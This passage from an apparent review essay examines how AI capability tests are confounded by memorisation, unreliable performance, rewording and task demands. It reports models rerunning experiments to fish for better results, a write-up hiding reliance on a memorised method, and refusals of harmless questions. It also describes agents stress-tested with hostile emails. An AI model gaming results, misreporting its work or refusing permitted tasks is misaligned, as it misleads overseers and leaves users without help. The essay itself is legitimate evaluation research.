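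In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that write and analyse computer code. They made small changes to the input that a person would ignore, increased them step by step, and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. They reasoned that a model that has memorised an exact text should fail abruptly when the text changes, while one that has learned the general pattern should get worse gradually.

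One result supports this reasoning. StarCoder had some of the largest drops, up to 0.8, on problems from APPS, a benchmark that StarCoder's developers had included in its training data. But Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a large drop could also mean that the model had never learned enough to solve the changed problems. Small drops are ambiguous too. Djiré and colleagues found very small drops on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, and suggest that the models had learned to generalise, but a model that gave every program the same verdict would show no drop at all.

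Djiré and colleagues treat a sharp fall in scores as a possible sign of memory, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis consider memory as a reason why scores might not fall. Both ideas are plausible, because a model might recall an answer only when it sees the exact wording, or it might recognise an item from a few surviving words. Testers therefore have to say in advance which kind of memory they suspect and how they expect it to affect scores after the change in question, because otherwise almost any result can look like memorisation.

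If the score stays the same after the numbers change, simple recall of the old answers can't explain it. The model may still be using a shortcut that works after the change, just as the cues in MNLI remain when the nouns are removed.

### Inventing a method that the model already knew

Memory can also affect tests that take days and have no answer key. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested whether models can invent new ways to train AI. The models had to develop a training method that improved on a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

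Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for slower training and excluding improvements that came from outside the method. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

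Some of the apparent gains came from rerunning nearly identical experiments so that random variation would eventually produce a better result. Both models did this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch AI was right to exclude these gains, because someone with a useless method could have obtained them the same way. The rest of the work is better evidence. The models proposed methods, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so their failure to match SDPO is evidence that they can't make such a discovery under these conditions. But this is only one task, and the result may not hold for easier discoveries.

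While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, but the model had searched the starting code for that name and built its method on a partial version of SDPO. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorisation. Someone who saw only the score and the write-up might have credited Astra with inventing the method.

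Astra's score is still evidence that it could turn a method it knew into partly working code, which is useful in research even when the idea is somebody else's. Its implementation didn't match the original result, though. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. For these two models, the test measured how well they could carry out a known idea, so it doesn't show whether they could have invented it.

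### Moral reasoning and the facsimile problem

Moral advice raises the same difficulty, and there is often no agreed answer to mark it against. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations).

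Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, explained the proposed remedies to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Testers need unfamiliar moral dilemmas, because models have been trained on the standard ones and the experts' commentary on them. Testers should also vary both details that matter and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. A competent model's judgement should change when that detail is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Varying details in this way applies Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts to ethics.

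May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence. The argument in the paper supports a weaker conclusion, that existing tests haven't shown it.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct signs of imitation. They gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas and had another model sort the replies by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the replies, compared with about 20% for typical human adults. The average stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next, and they conclude that the models produced a fixed style of talk whatever the problem.

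That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A stage describes the kind of reason someone gives, which needn't change with the dilemma. A person who always reasons from principle would stay at the same stage while reaching a different verdict on each dilemma. A more telling finding is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, which suggests that the stated reasons hadn't produced the choices.

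Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, questioned models about their arguments instead. They reasoned that an imitation should break down under challenges to its individual steps. For each of 200 ambiguous dilemmas, one model identified the type of argument the tested model had used and asked the critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely the consequences are. Two models then scored the replies.

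All nine tested models defended their arguments well above the minimum standard. This makes the crudest kind of imitation less likely, but their training data contains many replies to objections, so a good defence could also be an imitation. A good defence also doesn't show that the argument led to the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. The main type of argument differed between the two on at least a fifth of the dilemmas in every model for which they could make the comparison.

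## Repeated and reworded tests: what unreliable performance shows

A model that relies on a shortcut or a memorised answer can be right every time without doing the task. Other models solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, or solve it in one wording and fail in another. A model with these mixed results may have the capability but use it unreliably, or it may lack the capability and sometimes succeed by luck. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to look at which attempts fail as well as how many.

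### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs on a problem is right, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* are right. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that succeeds in 70% of its attempts to rebook a flight. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

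Testers don't know *p*, so they run the model several times and count its successes. Suppose it gets a problem right on five of six runs. Any four of those runs include a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six, and in five of them all four runs are right, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that, for pass@k, using all such subsets gives the true value on average. Some benchmarks instead estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 48% here and tends to overstate reliability when there are few runs.

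*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels success in at least one of three tries (pass@3) "capability" and success in all three (pass^3) "reliability". It finds that models score two to three times as high on the first measure as on the second. But pass@3 is a lenient test of capability, since someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has an 87.5% chance of getting a given question right at least once in three tries.

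### Capability as a small chance of success

Some researchers nevertheless require only a very low success rate for a capability. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, say that a question is within a model's capability if its chance of answering correctly exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They need a threshold because a model that samples its tokens has some chance of producing any given text, as UNIFORM does. If 256 runs produce no right answer, they can be 95% confident that the model's chance of answering correctly is below about 1.2%.

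*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a problem as solvable if the model's chance of success is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight tries. It treats a chance below about 2.3% as incapability and anything in between as transitional. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore has the capability by Kim and colleagues' definition but is only transitional by this one.

A rare success is stronger evidence of an ability when a model without that ability would be less likely to produce it, so a single low threshold for success rates can't suit every task. If a model writes a correct 200-line program once in a hundred tries, luck is a poor explanation, because random text would practically never work. One right answer in a hundred tries at a yes-or-no question wouldn't be evidence of ability, though it might show a strong preference for the wrong answer.

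Capability in this sense can also fall as accuracy rises. Suppose one model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 5% of the time, while another solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one never. The second model has higher average accuracy, but with a hundred tries at each problem, the first will almost certainly solve both at least once and the second won't. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but it no longer solved 16.7% of the problems it had previously solved one to four times in 256 runs.

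Long problems show how arbitrary the threshold can be. A model that has an independent 30% chance of getting each step right will solve a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time. A tester would probably see no success in 128 runs and record that the model can't solve the problem. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model will solve the whole problem about 17% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts this as a new capability, although the model has only improved at steps it could already sometimes do.

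Pass@k also measures performance only under the conditions in which the tester repeats the task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave agents everyday tasks in simulated personal apps, such as changing the user's password for the payment app Venmo. They then added hazards, such as an email from an acquaintance asking for a change the user didn't want. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the original tasks on a single try. With the hazards present, it completed only 44%, even when a task counted as completed if any of four tries succeeded. A tester who only retried the tasks with the hazards present would have missed much of what the model could do.

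### Failures that return to the same tasks

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume a single success rate, but a model's rate usually varies from task to task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of runs. If that had been its chance of success on every task, its chance of getting a given task right 20 times in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. Its pass^20 score, which gives partial credit for a task with 19 successes, was 46.9%. The model must therefore have been almost perfectly reliable on many tasks and poor on many others.

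Kimi-K3, by contrast, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%, so its failures were spread over many tasks that it could sometimes complete. Both models are unreliable, but a user could learn which tasks not to give Astra, whereas Kimi-K3 might fail at almost any task.

In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) equaled its pass^3 (the share solved all three times) in one category. The model must therefore have solved each task in that category on all three attempts or on none. Repeating a task that a model never gets right won't reveal a hidden ability, though changing the conditions might.

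### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Some of these changes alter the right answer, but they are supposed to leave the required skill and the difficulty the same.

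The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they used seven models to select the variants in the same way. They also required at least three of four people to answer the original correctly. Because this selection favored questions that models get wrong, the scores probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions.

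This selection was less severe than it may sound. A question that each of the five models answered correctly 97% of the time would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one error in the 20 tries. And 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers did not pick questions based on those models' mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on each model and estimated the scores for four runs per question, or sixteen per family. The table gives the results for the five best models.

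| Model | Single run right | At least one of four runs on a question right | All four runs on a question right | All sixteen runs in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

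All five scored 100% for getting at least one of the sixteen runs right. On average, they got all sixteen right in 85.8% of families. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors should get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time, so the errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case because its first three scores are almost the same. It got nearly every question right on every run and about 2% wrong on every run.

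### Whether a failed question shows a missing ability

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of the underlying capability, because the models nearly always solve at least one question in each family. The 100% scores only weakly support this conclusion, since a model that always failed three of the four questions and always solved the fourth would also score 100%.

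The better evidence is the pattern of failures within families. If a model lacked the skill a family tests, a failure on one question should usually come with failures on the others. But across the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them all on a single question. Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen runs right in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated.

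Different models also tended to fail the same variant of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, but failed the other three variants in only 11 of 324 runs combined. Something about that variant must have made it harder, even though the researchers had checked that its logic matched the others.

Repeated failure on one question could still show that a model lacks a narrower ability. In 16% of failures, the mistake involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. A model could count separate keys perfectly but be unable to count bunched ones. Its failures would then be evidence that it can't count overlapping objects, but only weak evidence that it can't count.

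The wrong answers help to show which failures were real attempts. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, judged that 40% of the failed cases were near misses, with a count off by one or a single wrong element. We would expect near misses from a model that was counting but counted badly. In another 8% of wrong runs, the tested model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Such an answer suggests that the model was reciting the old solution rather than solving the new riddle. The percentages are approximate because they rest on a model's judgement, though a second model gave similar figures for most categories.

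People make mistakes on these questions too. Without tools, the human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a somewhat inflated figure because the researchers had removed questions that more than one of the four people missed. Nobody would infer from the volunteers' mistakes that they could not count or read. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer each question repeatedly, so no human score is comparable to the models' 85.8%.

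### The same order in different words

Jiang and Zhai (October 2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested rewording more strictly, using only changes that kept the right answer the same. Their problems describe people standing in a line. Each problem lists statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order, then asks whether one person is in front of another. The reworded version reverses the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list again. The number of people ranged from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of problems at each size.

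For each pair, a model can be right both times, wrong both times, or right once and wrong once. If *R*, *D* and *U* are the shares of pairs with these three results, then

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1 and mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

With four names, GPT-4.1 got 97.0% of the pairs right in both wordings. With 1,024 names, it got 56.8% right in both, 32.7% right in only one, and 10.5% wrong in both.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of inconsistency. Across all sizes, GPT-5-mini got 70% of the original problems and 72% of the reworded ones right, even though its two answers disagreed on 32.9% of the pairs. The accuracies were similar because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right almost cancelled out.

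Agreement between answers can be just as misleading. A model that answers "yes" to every question will always give matching answers, and it will be right half the time if "yes" is correct for half the questions. Jiang and Zhai found that Qwen3.5-9B had a strong tendency to answer "yes". With eight names, its two answers agreed on 75.3% of the pairs, but its accuracy was below 60%.

These results are for models that had to answer without written reasoning. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length, it got over 99% of both versions right on problems with up to 1,024 names, compared with 77.1% and 82.6% without reasoning. On a separate set with 2,048 names, it got 94.0% of the original problems right but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. Length may not be the only reason the larger problems were harder, since the researchers also used a different method to choose which statements to reword.

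Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their problems allow a shortcut. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one statement. If Amy is one of them and her statement puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front of the whole line. A model could use this one statement and ignore the other thousand. The shortcut would fail on a question about two people in the middle, so right answers to the existing questions don't show that a model can link many statements. A model that answers wrongly may still be able to reason, because it may have had trouble finding the statement in a long text.

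### The case against discarding inconsistent answers

A model that answers "yes" to one wording of an ordering problem and "no" to the other fails the behavioural test for attempts, so a tester following Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard the pair. But the wrong answer may have been a real attempt. If so, the test removes failures that should count against the capability.

Jiang and Zhai do not calculate how much discarding inconsistent pairs could change a score, but it can be estimated from their figures. Of every 1,000 pairs with 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 would get 568 right both times, 105 wrong both times, and 327 right only once. Its mean accuracy is 73.1%. If the tester discards the 327 inconsistent pairs, 568 of the remaining 673 are right, and the score rises to 84.4%. The other figures in the last column below come from the same calculation.

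| Model and problem size | Right both times | Wrong both times | Right once | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 4 names | 97.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,024 names | 56.8% | 10.5% | 32.7% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, all sizes | 54.6% | 12.6% | 32.9% | 71.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, all sizes | 33.2% | 24.1% | 42.7% | 54.5% | 57.9% |

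The calculation applies only half of the behavioural test. The other half, which Jiang and Zhai's pairs don't include, would change the order of the people and check that the answer changes when it should. This check would also exclude a model that always says "yes".

Keeping only the questions a model answers consistently inflates its score more as the tester adds wordings. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, and the tester puts each question in ten wordings. The model will get all ten right for about 0.6% of questions and all ten wrong for about 0.01%. If the tester keeps only the questions with ten matching answers, the model will score about 98%. When the answers are numbers, two wordings may be enough to produce this effect, because a model that makes erratic mistakes will rarely give the same wrong number twice.

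### What to do with the inconsistent answers

The simplest remedy is to report how much the tester discarded. In the example with ten wordings, readers would interpret a score of 98% very differently if they knew the tester had discarded more than 99% of the questions. For GPT-4.1 with 1,024 names, the tester could give a range, from 56.8% if every inconsistent pair counts as a failure to 84.4% if inconsistent pairs are excluded. With four names, the range is only 97.0% to 99.5%, so how the tester treats inconsistent answers hardly matters.

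Reporting the share doesn't show whether the discarded answers were attempts or guesses. If GPT-4.1 worked out 46% of the long problems and guessed at the rest, its accuracy would be about 73% and about 27% of its pairs would be inconsistent. If it attempted every problem and made independent mistakes 27% of the time, its accuracy would be the same, but about 39% of its pairs would be inconsistent. The real figure was 32.7%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points for 200 pairs, so it doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

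Running each wording several times would help. If a model is right on eight runs out of ten with each wording, the change of wording made no difference, and the four wrong answers should count as failures unless some other action explains them. If it is right ten times with one wording and never with the other, the wording matters, and the tester should find out what the model is responding to. The invariance check should therefore compare success rates or patterns of answers rather than single outputs. This change is compatible with the conditional analysis, which doesn't depend on one particular test for attempts.

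Jiang and Zhai sent each original problem to the models a second time. Across all sizes, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 75.1% of the time when the problem was identical and 67.1% when it was reworded, so most of its inconsistency could have arisen without any rewording. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time on identical problems and 87.9% on reworded ones, so wording probably mattered more for that model. Jiang and Zhai caution that the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of wording exactly, because a model may also be less certain about the reworded problem.

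### How reliable is reliable enough

The definitions in these studies differ widely in how much success they require. Kim and colleagues may accept one success in a thousand tries. Jiang and Zhai require a model to solve every problem of the relevant kind, whatever its size or wording, and conclude that even strong models fail. By that standard, a person who occasionally makes a mistake with a list of a thousand names would not count as able to put people in order.

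Treating ability as a matter of degree is more informative than deciding that a model can or cannot do a task. GPT-4.1, for example, orders four people almost perfectly and a thousand people much less well when it has to answer immediately. A description by degree is also more stable. Jiang and Zhai simulated repeating their tests and looked for the size at which GPT-5's agreement between wordings first fell below 85%. They found the same size only half the time, because the model's scores were so close to 85%. The overall shape of its decline changed much less.

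Someone deciding whether to use or release a model still needs a yes-or-no verdict. The threshold should depend on the consequences of a failure and on whether anyone can recognise a success. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can use a model that finds a proof once in a hundred tries, since the software will reject the other 99. The same success rate is alarming if the task is harmful and an attacker can retry without penalty, because 300 tries would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

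For unattended work, even a high success rate may be too low. If the bookkeeper gives a model 200 columns of invoices a month and wants a 95% chance of a month without errors, the model has to be right about 99.97% of the time. Kelly and colleagues take a similar view of reliability when they count refusals as failures, because they think a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. Counting refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score for all sixteen runs from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, though it isn't evidence that the model can't count mugs.

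## Comparisons of test conditions: failures that have another cause

Some wrong answers come from an obstacle in the test rather than a missing ability, and a tester can't tell which from the score alone. To find out, the tester can keep the model and the queries fixed, change one background condition, and check whether the model then answers correctly.

### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure on a test of some competence always means the competence is missing. An auxiliary factor is anything outside the competence that lowers the score. In the mirror test, for example, researchers put a mark on an animal and check whether it uses its reflection to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself will still fail if it doesn't care about the mark.

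Millière and Rathkopf consider it a bias to doubt, without justification, models' successes more readily than their failures. One possible justification is that models have read much of the web, so they are more likely than people to succeed from memory. That is a good reason to check their successes more carefully, but it doesn't make their failures more informative. The linguist Roni Katzir offered another justification in 2023, arguing that a model's errors directly reflect its competence because, unlike a person, it gains nothing from extra time. Models that write out their reasoning do gain from extra time, so this argument no longer holds.

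Auxiliary factors include demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as real if it lowers performance, and as auxiliary if it is conceptually separate from the competence in question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives an arithmetic example. Larger numbers make a sum harder, whereas turning the sum into a word problem adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic.

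Millière and Rathkopf illustrate a limit on computation with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, so its first answer was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

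### Asking about grammar and measuring it

A tester can find out whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" in two ways. One is to ask which sentence is better English. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, the newest of them a version of GPT-3.5. (Millière and Rathkopf credit the "Every child" example to Hu and Frank, but it comes from this earlier paper.)

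On 735 pairs of sentences, models did better when Hu and Levy compared the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences than when Hu and Levy asked them which sentence was better. To answer the question, a model also has to work out what "better" means and connect its choice to the label "1" or "2". Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model has failed to learn the grammatical rule.

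In a 2023 study, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and said "yes" too readily. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models were right nearly every time on all but one type of construction, on which people scored only 47.1%.

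The original study also let models answer freely but made people press one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same two-choice question as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people, while two older models remained close to chance. Some of the marking was also doubtful, because the original study counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical although 43% of the participants accepted sentences of this kind.

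The two older models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences but gave unreliable answers when asked which sentences were grammatical. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the claim. The probabilities are the relevant evidence for whether a model has learned English grammar. But a model used to correct students' essays has to give the right verdict when asked, so asking it directly is the right test for that purpose.

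Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and found that the gap in performance between more and less demanding tests tends to be larger in smaller models. In one comparison, the models either had to write the missing digits in a pattern or were scored on the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of answers. Part of that gap may be luck, because a model guessing at random will sometimes give the right option the highest probability but will almost never write the right digits. This difference in luck doesn't affect their grammar comparison, where guessing scores 50% by either method and the gap also shrank with size.

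These models are now old, but *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that a year later, newer models, especially small ones, still had trouble judging grammar explicitly. They often began by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, which can remove the feature being tested. For example, a model that turns "Every child have studied" into "All the children studied" has already removed the agreement error.

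### Nested sentences and forty practice trials

The verb "holds" in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has to agree with "man", although "cabinet" is closer and "keys" comes first. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of such sentences and checked whether the correct verb form got a higher probability than the incorrect one. The models were almost always right when the sentence had no phrase like "near the cabinet", but with one they did worse than chance if the middle noun was singular and the other two were plural. People had done better in an earlier experiment, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle by comparison.

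However, the people had received more help. They had completed 40 practice trials and were told after every trial whether they were right, whereas the models saw only the unfinished sentence. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) therefore tested a larger model, Chinchilla, with and without example sentences. With no examples, Chinchilla also did worse than chance in two of the hardest conditions. With two correct sentences before the question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", it made fewer errors than the people in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% in every condition.

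Chinchilla was larger than the models in the original study, but Lampinen compared its performance with and without examples on the same queries, so the difference came from the examples. The examples could have taught Chinchilla the structure it was supposed to know already. To check, Lampinen used eight examples with no nested sentences, and the model still did much better than the people had.

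A more likely explanation is that the examples showed the model what kind of text to continue. Chinchilla had learned from web pages full of jokes and hurried comments, where ungrammatical text may be a good prediction of the next words. Lampinen compares testing such a model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the examples probably led the model to attempt the intended task.

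The claim that Chinchilla outperformed people is less secure. The people read Italian and had to spot errors, while the model read English and had to choose the next verb. Lampinen also found that people did no better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after their training, but only 55 people took part, too few to establish how much they learned during the experiment.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

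In one letter puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types of such puzzles at least as well as university students. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet.

One way to check is with a "counterfactual task", which changes a familiar condition but keeps the general procedure the same. The term comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023). An example is addition in base nine, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62 as in base ten. Our usual sum, 23 + 34, would be a poor test because it is 57 in both bases. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, replaced the alphabet in the letter puzzles with a scrambled one.

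*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger test. Each prompt included the new alphabet, which had up to 20 letters moved or used symbols instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right overall and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3 got 49% right and GPT-4 45%, and both got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' reasoning by analogy was less robust than people's.

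In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), the original researchers argue that models failed the new puzzles because these require counting along an unfamiliar list, which models of the time did badly. If so, a model that could count by other means should succeed, so they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people. Without code, it did much worse.

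That comparison changed more than the counting. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only the answer, but with code it could also reason in words, which might have helped by itself. A pattern in the results with code is better evidence. On one type of puzzle with steps of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. It had used code to measure the step only in the one it got right, and in the other nine it had assumed the step was one letter. A difficulty with counting explains this pattern better than a general inability to see analogies, although Webb and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

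Other results suggest that trouble with counting wasn't the only cause of the failures. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could name the letter before or after a given one in a scrambled alphabet, and they usually could. Puzzles with steps of one letter require little more counting than that. In another test, models had to complete a grid of digits. When the gap moved from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. This test involved no alphabet, and GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine trial cases. Something other than a lack of the capability may explain the drop, since a gap at the end lets a model simply continue the text, but that explanation would need its own test.

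Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

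In the earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the puzzles with steps of two, so four of the five models now do better. This doesn't settle why GPT-4 failed, because Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code. The models may also have seen similar puzzles in training, since all the puzzles use a single scrambled alphabet.

Some of the remaining failures may not be failures of reasoning. In one type of puzzle, the model has to correct a wrong letter in a sequence. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. GPT-4 got all ten wrong in the 2024 study, but each answer followed an alternative rule that also fitted the example. In a sorting puzzle, for example, if "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the rule might be "put the letters in order" or "swap the second and fourth letters". Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so a model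 that consistently chose the other rule would score close to zero. Grouping the wrong answers by the rule they follow would show how often this happened.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, whose results many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that a tester can make steadily harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

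The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, though they had tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had caused the failures. The models had to list every move, and the longest lists did not fit within their output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, which restrict how pairs of people can cross in a small boat, had no solution. When Lawsen asked the models to write a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves, they did well.

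The output limit explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available. But the collapse came at around eight to ten disks, and ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) later let models work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The models still began to fail at around eight disks.

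The complaint about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and those puzzles should not count against any model. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These crossings are easier than their size suggests, because that many pairs can cross only in a boat that holds at least four people, and such a boat lets them all cross by repeating one short pattern. Unsolvable puzzles also don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed a solvable crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could complete the 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi with five disks.

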